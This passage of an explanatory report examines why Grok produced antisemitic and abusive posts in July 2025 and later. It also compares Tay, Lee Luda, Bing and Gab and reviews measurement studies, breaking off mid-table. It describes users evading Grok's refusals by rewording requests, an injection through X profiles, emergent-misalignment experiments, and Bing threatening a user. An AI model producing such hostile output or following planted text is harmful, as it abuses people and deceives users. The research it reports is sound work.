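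A short instruction can certainly move a model's politics. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fortune (2025) that editing a system prompt changes a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. The Times's audit gives an example. On 8 July Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, The Decoder reports, and by 11 July, under new instructions, it called the idea "subjective fluff" and put the number at two. The earlier answer is interesting for its date. On the day the reply bot was recommending Hitler, the version of Grok that the newspaper tested was still giving a liberal answer about gender. (xAI deleted the published line that same day, so it is unclear which prompt produced the answer.)

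Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether outsiders can detect such edits from a model's answers alone. Their method is to ask a model the same few general questions many times before and after a suspected change. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compare the averages of the earlier and later answers. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. If fewer than one shuffle in 20 gives a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that someone has changed the prompt.

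In one experiment, researchers wrote system prompts that told a model to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief, then asked it only general questions about politics. For each of three models, their method gave the right verdict on 98 to 100 of 100 pairs of prompts. For a realistic test, they took the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4 and wrote one altered version with a conservative Christian outlook. The method was right in all 50 comparisons.

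So a few sentences about outlook affect answers, including Grok's, on subjects those sentences never mention. This makes it plausible that instructions that didn't mention Jews changed what Grok wrote about them. But the method detects any difference, including harmless ones, and does not measure hostility. In earlier work that Kröger and Barkett cite, typing errors in a prompt were enough to trigger it. An audit of this kind running in July could have detected a change within hours of each edit, but someone would still have had to read the answers to learn that they were antisemitic.

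### The instructions to offend and to mirror

The revived instructions fit the timing much better. If they were the cause, hostile output should have surged after about 11 pm Pacific on Monday 7 July, stayed within the public reply bot, and ended when xAI removed them, which is roughly what happened. Reports at the time consistently described Grok as behaving normally in private chat, and the hostile output did not resume when xAI switched public replies back on without these instructions.

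The content of the instructions also matches the posts. An instruction to reflect the tone and language of a post would lead Grok to answer obscene abuse of a politician in Polish with more obscene abuse in Polish. xAI also told Grok to keep its replies engaging and not to repeat what the post already contained, which encouraged it to add something. When a user asked who the woman in the screenshot was, a name and a short description would have been a complete answer, but Grok added the remark about the surname.

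The range of targets supports this explanation too. Within the same day or so, Grok also abused Polish prime minister Donald Tusk, insulted Erdoğan and Atatürk, and wrote rape fantasies about Will Stancil. Instructions that set Grok's tone but let the thread determine the target would produce this sort of range. Teaching Grok to dislike Jews in particular would not explain its abuse of Tusk.

xAI's own experiments should be the best evidence here, since only xAI could run the real bot with and without each line. The company reported the result as a list of three guilty instructions and gave no figures. It did not say how many threads it re-ran, how often each version produced hostile output, or whether the published line was in place during the runs. Any of these could change the conclusion. If removing the three lines cut hostile replies from 30 per cent to none, they were the cause. If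 it cut them from 30 per cent to ten, something else was at work too.

xAI also had an interest in the answer. An old piece of code that an update switched on by accident is a more comfortable culprit than the model it was about to replace with Grok 4, or than its owner's wish for a less "woke" assistant. None of this means the finding is wrong, and the timing supports it independently. It does mean that the claim about these three lines in particular, as opposed to the revived set as a whole, depends on xAI's word.

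The main facts that this explanation leaves out are the weekend's replies, which came before the update.

### Posts read in from X

The reply bot reads the thread it is answering, and it can search X and the web. xAI wrote that the faulty update had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", so xAI considered the posts themselves a cause. If xAI is right, Grok's hostile replies should resemble what it had read, even in their wording.

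Much of Grok's antisemitic output resembled posts already on X. "Every damn time" was an established antisemitic meme there before Grok used it. CBS News reports that users thought Grok was taking its information about Steinberg from far-right troll accounts. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts the results on X, pointed out that an edit to Grok's prompt that week had removed lines telling it to be cautious about X posts and search results, which would have made the problem worse.

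Copying may also explain the volume. A group of American senators and representatives complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Probably, Grok's first uses of the trope spread, users quoted them back with questions, and every new thread then contained the words that xAI had told the bot to match. That seems more likely than 100 users each drawing the same trope out of Grok independently. The letter does not describe the threads, so this explanation is a reconstruction.

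Angus Johnston objected that Grok started one antisemitic thread with no bigoted post before it. This is evidence that Grok wasn't copying the thread, but weaker evidence that it wasn't copying material from elsewhere on X. Grok may have picked up such material through a search, or from another conversation about the same account, and neither would be visible in the thread.

Grok 4 shows the effect of retrieved text more clearly, because the revived instructions applied only to the reply bot. Grok 4 searched the web for its surname and answered "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the model's instructions rather than retraining it. As Willison documented, the company added an instruction that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, and told the model to avoid searching in these cases. It later added the words "even when asked".

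So a neutral question was enough, with no provocation and no instruction to match anyone's tone. Patrick Hall, who spoke to NPR about the July posts, made the general point that chatbots with live internet access carry more risk. This failure was milder than the one on 8 July, because Grok 4 repeated a name it had found, and xAI's account does not suggest that it went on to attack anyone. It could find the name only because the reply bot had made it famous a few days earlier.

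Extremist posts supplied the material, but some other change made the reply bot start repeating it. The posts cannot explain why the outbreak began when it did, because X had plenty of antisemitic posts in June and the bot was already processing them.

### Users who provoked it

Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Many posts fit this explanation, as people asked leading questions about Hollywood and Hitler, and neo-Nazi accounts pushed for worse. But if compliance was the only cause, Grok should have been hostile only when someone wanted it to be, and should have backed down when users objected.

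Critics usually cite Johnston's thread against Musk on this point. The remark that TechCrunch quoted describes the thread without identifying it. The description would fit the Steinberg exchange, which was among the most widely shared and also opened with an innocent question, so the two may be the same case. Other outlets recorded the same behaviour themselves. CBS News found that Grok admitted several times to having misidentified the woman, then continued making antisemitic comments about "Steinberg", sometimes later in the same conversation. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok brought her up unprompted in other posts, including the one that invoked Hitler.

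Grok's persistence is weaker evidence against Musk's explanation than it first appears. A bot that agrees with whoever spoke last would also apologise to one user and then revert when the next one egged it on, and CBS News does not say who wrote what in between. But Musk's explanation doesn't account for the unprompted remarks, first about the surname and then about Steinberg in other posts.

Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, thought the important question was whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), he argued that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things is "less interesting" unless it indicates how the model normally performs. That is hard to judge with Grok, because Musk had promised a chatbot that would not shy away from outrage. The two causes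 may also be connected. xAI found that its instructions had made the bot easier to lead. If that is right, the prodding worked on 8 July because of those instructions.

A company can change how readily its model complies with users' requests. Dutta and colleagues put the same escalating request to many models, and some refused almost at once. xAI knew that users would test Grok, since Musk had invited them to notice a difference, so its failure under such predictable pressure was partly a flaw in the model.

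### A voice learned in training

The last explanation is that xAI had trained the model itself to have an abrasive right-wing voice, so small influences could change its output a lot. xAI denies this.

The edits that xAI has blamed may not fully explain Grok's replies, since the weekend's replies came before any of them. Musk also wanted to retrain Grok on a corrected body of human knowledge, and in June he asked X users for material. Business Insider reported on internal documents in which xAI told the workers who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias", a term that covered racism and antisemitism.

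A series of experiments that began in February 2025 examines how training a model on an unrelated subject could lead it to praise Hitler. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used about 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the model did not disclose to the user. None of the examples concerned politics or history. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. Fortune (2025) reported that some answers praised Nazis. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

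The control experiment matters more for Grok than the main result. When the researchers presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, the broad change in the model largely disappeared. The difference was the apparent intention of whoever wrote the code.

Later work found the effect with training data other than code. After OpenAI trained a model to give incorrect advice on car maintenance, the model gave a misaligned answer when asked for ways to make money quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the research, Evans (2025) says the effect is stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appears in models not yet trained on human preferences. Evans suggests that training rewards malice in one area while nothing counteracts it in others.

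*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined the models' internal activity to find what makes these traits shift together. Like refusal, other behavioural tendencies often correspond to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. The study found a small group of directions, present before any fine-tuning, that represents something like the kind of character the model is writing as. Fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data drew on these directions. The researchers then interfered with them and counted misaligned answers.

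| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data | 27.7% |
| Same, but removed the persona directions from the model's activity throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, but removed the directions only from the training updates | 26.6% |
| Did no fine-tuning, and added the persona directions to the model's activity | Up to 45.4% |

The last row is the one most relevant to Grok. The model had no harmful training, but up to 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned after a character it already contained was strengthened. One interpretation of these results is that a model infers from its examples what kind of person wrote them, then writes as that person on every subject. A system prompt also provides evidence about an author. If xAI describes Grok as unafraid to offend the politically correct, and the thread it is replying to is full of extremists,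 the model may adopt the character of someone who writes like that, including that person's opinions of Jews.

This would explain how instructions about tone turned into opinions, but it is an extrapolation. The experiments changed models by training or direct interference, not by prompts, and none used Grok. Their harmful data was also plainly bad, like insecure code or wrong advice, whereas a blunt or right-wing style is not malicious in itself. Training on the replies to Musk's appeal would be closer to the experiments, since the replies included obvious falsehoods, but there is no evidence that xAI had used them by 8 July.

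Several facts count against training as the main cause. A change in the model should have appeared everywhere the model was used, but private chat stayed normal. The change should also have continued after the revived instructions were gone. Only weeks earlier, Grok had given the answer about right-wing violence that annoyed Musk. Hansen told Fortune that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots, but a test by the researcher David Rozado soon after its 2023 launch placed it on the left, slightly further left than ChatGPT.

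The reply bot and the private chat may, however, have been running different models. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays Walls's theory that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 behind the reply bot before announcing the model. Early in the episode, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. Grok 4 had a related habit. The Decoder reports that it looked up Musk's views before answering a question on immigration, but not one about the best type of mango, and that nothing in its prompt told it to consult him. The habit must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from training combined with the model's knowledge of who made it. The theory would explain the weekend's oddities, but the evidence for it is a similarity in behavior, and CBS News identifies the model as Grok 3.

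Outsiders could have answered part of this question in July 2025. xAI had published the revived instructions and was selling programmers access to Grok 3, so anyone could have run the model with those instructions, removed each line in turn, and counted the antisemitic replies. They could not have reproduced the software that fed threads to the bot, or checked that the model on sale was the same one used on X. xAI has since discontinued Grok 3 and, unlike Grok 1 and Grok 2, has not released it for download.

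## What other hostile episodes have there been?

Grok produced hostile output before July 2025 and has done so several times since. Most of these episodes are easier to explain than its praise of Hitler, because each had one main cause: an instruction from the company, a request from a user, or material the model took in from outside.

### South Africa and the Holocaust, 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's public reply bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. This is the conspiracy theory that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of extermination. Several replies also mentioned "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song about violence toward white farmers. A month earlier, Grok had fact-checked a post by Musk on the same subject and answered that no trustworthy source backed the claim. In May, when people asked about the change, it replied that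 its creators had told it to treat the genocide as real and racially motivated.

xAI confirmed the essential part of Grok's description of its own instructions, which would be weak evidence alone. The company announced that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, which it corrected within hours. It had given a similar explanation in February 2025, after users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed that change on an employee who had acted alone.

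Grok's replies about "white genocide" in South Africa are a borderline case of hostile output. They insulted nobody directly, but the theory is an accusation of mass murder against Black South Africans, and Grok was spreading it to people who had asked about other things.

A few days later, Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that people had manipulated the figures for political purposes. When challenged, it attributed its answer to the same unauthorised change and wrote that xAI had fixed the problem, but it continued to state, falsely, that academics still debate the death toll. The edit may have caused this. If xAI's prompt told Grok to distrust the accepted view of one atrocity, Grok could have applied that instruction to another. The edit cannot explain a reply from November 2025, in which Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had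 been used to disinfect against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok was replying under a post by a convicted French denier, so the thread is a more likely source. Grok later wrote that the reply was wrong, and French prosecutors added it to an investigation of X.

### The undressing of real people

People had been using Grok to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie since at least May 2025, and by late December this had become a craze. A user only had to tag @grok under someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the bot posted the altered picture in the thread.

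Musk joined in on 31 December. Masnick and Bode, who write the technology blog Techdirt, recount that he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and answered "perfect" when it did. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Musk's posts probably account for much of the increase, though the craze was already growing and some of these users would have joined it without him.

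Several groups tried to measure how much of this output was sexual. The earliest was AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that audits algorithms. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), it collected images without filtering for content and used Google's Gemini to estimate the apparent ages of the people in them. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched the account for a full day. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The widest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X.

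| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, for Bloomberg | Posts by @grok over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
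| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million over 11 days; about 23,000 appeared to show children |

The CCDH extrapolated its totals from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and that the CCDH applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. The sample is large enough to make the estimate for all sexualised images quite precise. The figure for children depends on only 101 images, so the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Any mistakes about age would add to that uncertainty.

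A bigger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, along with sexual poses and fluids meant to look sexual, while the Times counted only women. This explains part of the gap between the Times's 1.8 million and the CCDH's 3 million. AI Forensics's figure of 2 per cent covers every picture of a young-looking person, clothed or not, so it isn't comparable with the CCDH's figure for children. These totals don't measure violations of consent either, because some of the images will have shown invented people, or users who had uploaded photos of themselves. Even if only a small fraction showed real people who had not agreed, the number of those images would still be very large compared with earlier collections. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for such material, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800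 people at its peak in 2023.

The targets were overwhelmingly women, including actresses, musicians and ordinary users of X. Many requests seem meant to humiliate the woman as much as to produce erotica. Users had Grok add blood and bruises to women's photos. They also had it put women in swastika bikinis, sometimes with their arms raised in a fascist salute, a trend Futurism dates to 7 January. One of these women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. AI Forensics also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's pictures.

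X first responded by warning users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, pointed out that X's safety team addressed child sexual abuse material but not fake intimate images of adults, which many countries also outlaw. Indicator also counted at least 30 posts that Musk published or reshared on 7 and 8 January celebrating Grok's features and growing user base.

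X first restricted the reply bot's image tools to paying users, then announced in mid-January that @grok would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics' follow-up study, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that people in minimal attire made up less than 10 per cent of images on X by 13 and 14 January, down from about half. Grok's website and app still accepted far more explicit requests, so the limit covered only one product. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described the problem as unsolved. Its examples included a Grok video of Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini.

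### Roasts and repeated profiles, 2026

In March 2026, users asked the reply bot for "vulgar roasts", and it produced abuse of Islam and Hinduism and jokes about dead footballers and football supporters. The subjects of the jokes included the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, a stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool fans; the Munich air crash of 1958, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players; and Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward who had died in a car crash the previous July. Rival fans in England have long chanted about such deaths, and clubs ban people for it.

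Unlike the guest of honour at a roast, who agrees to be insulted, the families of the dead had not agreed to any insults. Grok was asked for vulgar abuse and produced it, so a faulty instruction is not needed to explain these posts.

On Tuesday 11 August 2026, Grok posted in capital letters that Musk watches child pornography, a baseless accusation, and called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), users had written these sentences into their X profiles and then asked Grok to repeat what the profiles contained.

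A reply from Grok attributed the episode to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. The term doesn't quite fit here, because the users openly asked for the text and simply kept the offensive words out of the request. A check on incoming requests would have found only a harmless question about a profile. A check on finished replies ought to have stopped a call to assassinate anyone, and xAI had announced in July 2025 that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI is very unlikely to have wanted its bot to call for its owner's death, so this episode is better evidence of weak engineering than of a deliberate decision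 to allow abuse.

Later headlines about Grok and Nazis can be mistaken for reports of hostile output. For example, Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reported in November that the bot had criticised Musk for the company he keeps on X.

### Gab's characters and a model trained on 4chan

Gab's chatbots produce hostile output without being tricked into it. In early 2024 WIRED found almost 100 characters, including Hitler, Trump and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and reported that several questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. Some of this is role-play, and a user who opens a chat with Hitler has more or less asked for antisemitism. But Arya, the default assistant, could answer an ordinary historical question with Holocaust denial because of Gab's instructions. Gab intended this, so it had no malfunction to apologise for or fix.

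Few hostile episodes involving downloadable models are documented, mainly because people run them in private. The best-known one came from an experiment, not a product. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained an open model on more than three years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board notorious for racism on the forum 4chan. He then let it post there without telling the other users. It wrote about 15,000 messages in a day, in the board's usual style. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, disabled downloads after researchers objected.

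### Tay, Lee Luda and Bing

Three assistants that were not marketed as less filtered also produced hostile output. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that wrote like an American teenager. Tay repeated any sentence a user told it to, and it also learned from its conversations. Users, many of them organised through 4chan, sent it racist and antisemitic messages. It was soon praising Hitler and abusing feminists, sometimes without a user dictating the words. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, deleted the worst tweets and apologised.

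In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot in the character of a 20-year-old student. Within weeks it was telling users that it hated lesbians and making contemptuous remarks about Black and disabled people. Some users had steered the conversation towards these groups, but the model produced the contemptuous remarks itself. Scatter Lab had trained it on billions of private messages that couples had submitted to another of its apps, and it had learned the prejudices in those messages along with the way of talking. The company apologised and withdrew Luda after about three weeks, then released a rebuilt version in 2022.

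Bing was mostly hostile to the person using it. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine, running on an OpenAI model, and early testers reported that it sulked, insulted them and made threats. It compared one Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Marvin von Hagen, a student, had published its confidential instructions, and when it searched the web for his name and found this out, it told him he was a threat to its security. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Ten days after launch, the company capped conversations at five exchanges, then gradually relaxed the cap.

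Mirroring of tone therefore caused trouble at Microsoft more than two years before xAI's revived instructions told Grok to do it on purpose.

### Sorting the episodes by source

The table gives the main source of each episode. "Outside material" covers both text the model was trained on and text it read while answering. The last column gives a judgement on whether the seller's promise of a less restrained assistant helps explain the episode. The July 2025 episode is left out because all three sources contributed to it.

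| Episode | Main source | Does permissive marketing help explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, "white genocide", May 2025 | Company's instruction, which xAI calls unauthorised | No |
| Grok, Holocaust death toll, May 2025 | Unclear, possibly the same instruction | A little |
| Grok, Auschwitz, November 2025 | Probably outside material, from the thread | A little |
| Grok, undressed images, 2025–26 | Users' requests | Yes |
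| Grok, vulgar roasts, March 2026 | Users' requests | Yes |
| Grok, posts against Musk, August 2026 | Users' requests, using outside material | A little |
| Gab's Arya, 2024 | Company's instruction | Yes |
| Gab's Hitler and similar characters, 2024 | Company's instruction and users' requests | Yes |
| Tay, 2016 | Users' requests, then material learned from them | Not sold as permissive |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Outside material, from training | Not sold as permissive |
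| Bing, 2023 | Users' tone and outside material, in long chats | Not sold as permissive |

Bing fits this scheme least well. Nobody at Microsoft told it to threaten people and few testers asked it to, so some of the behaviour must have come from the model's training. Microsoft and OpenAI published little about that training.

Permissive marketing could contribute by attracting people who want to test the assistant's limits and by giving the seller a reason to leave out a filter that a rival would install. Both seem to have contributed to the image episode. xAI already sold a Spicy mode, its owner was publicly amused by the bikini pictures, and the company added the obvious restriction against undressing real people only after weeks of public anger. The roasts also fit this explanation, because vulgar insults on request are close to what xAI had advertised since 2023.

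The marketing explains much less about the South African replies. An employee with access to the system prompt could have inserted the same lines into a polite assistant, and the lapse was in xAI's control over its staff. Grok's doubts about the Holocaust may owe something to a brand built on distrust of mainstream sources, but promising that distrust is different from promising rudeness. As for the posts against Musk, nearly the same trick worked a decade earlier on Tay, which had no such marketing.

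So an assistant doesn't have to be sold as permissive to produce hostile output. The record is also mixed on whether a seller's attitude affects how quickly it acts afterwards. xAI shut off the reply bot's text within a day in July 2025, about as fast as Microsoft withdrew Tay and much faster than Scatter Lab withdrew Luda. But it was slow to act on the images, which were closer to something it was selling.

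### The defence that users prompted the abuse

xAI and Musk have repeatedly answered criticism by pointing to the people who typed the requests. Musk did so in July 2025, and again that November, when Grok was ranking him above LeBron James for fitness and he blamed "adversarial prompting". The fullest version is in a lawsuit that xAI filed in Texas on 14 July 2026 against one of its own users, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, reported.

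The defence has merit in this case. xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts under false names, that Grok refused his requests because they violated its rules, and that he kept rewording them to get around the refusals. To show that it polices its users, the company says it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). If the allegations are true, he bears heavy responsibility, as would anyone who used a camera or a photo editor for the same purpose. But The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that xAI's argument concedes that a persistent amateur could defeat the safeguards by rephrasing.

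The people suing xAI argue the reverse. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing three victims, alleges that the company knowingly designed and marketed a generator that could make sexual images of real people, including children, and refused to adopt the industry's standard protections. According to Michigan Public (2026), plaintiffs who joined the case in July also accuse xAI of not giving the authorities enough information about an alleged perpetrator. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

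The January images are better evidence than either side's pleadings of whether determined abusers were the cause. If they were, the requests should have been devious, and most were not. The full report by AI Forensics lists "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" among the most common words in users' prompts. The 20,000 images in its sample came from 8,500 users, too many to be a small group of experts in evading filters. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates online abuse, found that prolific posters did make a substantial share of the abusive images on 7 January, but they too could mostly get them with plain requests.

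The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under a tenth within two weeks as new limits on the tool took effect. This also counts against the defence, which implies that such limits should make little difference while the users stay the same. Some users may have lost interest or been unwilling to pay, but the Times saw Grok ignoring requests it had previously carried out, so the limits clearly caused part of the fall.

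Comparison with rivals supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. CIR notes that ChatGPT, which screens prompts before making a picture, and Google's Nano Banana, which prohibits explicit content, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". The word "visibly" matters because neither posts its pictures to a social network for everyone to see. Rivals' filters also miss some requests. When journalists tried comparable requests on Gemini in June, it refused one but fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

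xAI can also point to its terms of service, which forbid users to undress real people. Such a rule allows the company to punish a user afterwards, but it puts no limit on what the model will produce. Novak recalls that when Gizmodo tested the Spicy mode in August 2025, it undressed women more readily than men. Users who had seen the mode advertised, and then saw Musk enjoying the results, had little reason to think the company objected.

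Among the other episodes, the defence doesn't apply to the South African replies, which went to people who had asked about something else. It accurately describes the roasts and the posts against Musk, since users wanted exactly what they got, but it explains only why users tried, not why a bot that publishes under its owner's name complied. Microsoft could have used the same defence for Tay in 2016, with better evidence of an organised campaign. In its apology, the company described a coordinated attack but took full responsibility for not having foreseen the possibility.

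## Are permissive assistants measurably more hostile than others?

A list of scandals doesn't show how often assistants produce hostile replies. To study this, researchers have collected Grok's posts on X and given several assistants the same prompts. Grok refuses fewer unpleasant requests than most rivals, and in late 2025 it was the weakest of six assistants at challenging antisemitic claims. But toxic replies are a tiny share of its posts, and users usually asked for them or set the tone. The evidence supports only a limited answer, since nobody appears to have published a side-by-side count of how often different assistants produce hostile replies without being prompted to.

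### Why scandals are a poor guide to rates

Outsiders know Grok mainly from its public replies, and Musk's fame draws news coverage to the bad ones. Others can count an ugly reply from a private ChatGPT or Gemini chat only if the user saves and publishes it, and readers then have to rely on that user's account of what came earlier in the chat.

Scandals also don't show what share of an assistant's replies are hostile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bot posts a million public replies a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. That makes 100 hostile replies a day, enough for new screenshots every morning, while the other 999,900 attract no notice. Now suppose that a rival gives a million answers a day in private chat and one in 1,000 is hostile. The press may never see any of its 1,000 hostile answers a day. Anyone judging by headlines would think the first bot was more hostile, although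 the rival's rate is ten times higher.

An assistant can also have a low average rate of hostile output and still produce a lot of it in a single hour. In July 2025, according to American legislators, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. At the imaginary bot's volume of about 42,000 replies an hour, that would be roughly one reply in 400, and over a year those 100 replies would barely change the average. A useful measurement therefore has to cover bad days as well as ordinary ones, and separate swearing from calls for a second Holocaust.

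### What Grok posts on an ordinary day

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied what people want from the reply bot. They randomly sampled Grok's replies on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and matched each with the post that prompted it, producing 169,137 pairs. They then used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to sort the prompts by purpose.

| What the user wanted | Share of prompts |
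|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% |
| A check on whether a claim was true | 17.8% |
| Debate | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| An explanation, summary or translation of a post | 4.4% |
| Harassment | 0.4% |

The harassment category comes to about 680 prompts. Examples include a request to make a person in a picture bald and obese, and "How can you be this dumb?", which may have been aimed at Grok. Two research assistants labelled 500 of the pairs by hand and agreed with the model fairly well but far from perfectly. Because the category is so rare, a modest number of errors could change its share considerably. The harassment figure describes what users wanted, not how Grok answered, and it leaves out some requests for insults because Bobek and colleagues put "roast me" under humour.

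The median reply had only 44 views and no likes, though the target could be among those viewers. Four in five prompts were replies in an existing thread, where casual readers are less likely to see the answer. The posts that become scandals are therefore unusual in both content and reach.

The best source on the replies themselves is a larger collection, *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which contains 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts by Grok and its users. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar qualities. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 per cent. It labelled 150 of these obscene, 117 toxic in a general way, 63 insults and 36 sexually explicit. It found no threats and no identity attacks, its category for abuse of people as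 members of a group.

Some of the 366 replies contain swearing but no hostility. In one case, a user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added, and it did. Counting only the insults gives roughly one reply in 6,500, though some of the generally toxic replies were also insulting.

Three annotators read every flagged reply to find out what had led to it. They concluded that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted, and they described two common causes. Some users told Grok to play a character, such as Snoop Dogg, and so requested the result. Others swore or were abusive, and Grok copied their manner. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok replied with a correct explanation of muscle proteins in profane slang. Such users set the tone but don't ask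 for abuse, so this kind of hostility is neither fully requested nor fully unprompted.

The absence of identity attacks looks odd, given that the period includes 8 July, the worst day. But the collection is good evidence only about ordinary days. xAI deleted many of the posts from 8 July, which explains part of the absence and is why Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound. Their sampling explains some of the rest. In July they collected about 150 conversations every six hours, half their usual number, so the 16 hours in which the faulty instructions were active would have yielded about 400 threads. The classifier probably missed some attacks too. "Every damn time", said of a Jewish surname, contains no slur or threat. Outside English, the researchers scored only six languages, not including Polish, so Grok's abuse of Donald Tusk would probably have been missed as well.

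It also contains failed attempts at provocation. One user demanded to know how the heroine of a Japanese cartoon would handle "jewish subversion". Grok praised her bravery and replied that the phrase didn't belong in such a cheerful show. The researchers found that Grok typically handled trolls with this kind of playful deflection. The deflection isn't hostile, but Grok also doesn't tell the user that the idea is antisemitic.

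No figure comparable to the 0.09 per cent exists for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose answers mostly stay in private chats. The closest comparison would be AskPerplexity, the search company Perplexity's reply bot on X, but neither team measured its replies.

### Refusing less is not the same as insulting more

Benchmarks allow comparison because researchers can give every model the same prompts, but many benchmarks count refusals. A low refusal rate mostly indicates how an assistant will respond when a user asks for something nasty, not whether it will become hostile without being asked, as Bing did in 2023.

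The most direct test of a model sold as low-refusal comes from its own maker. Nous Research ran each model five times on the 166 prompts of its refusal test and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in the three categories where Nous counts refusal as correct. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores as of August 2025:

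| Model | Score |
|---|---|
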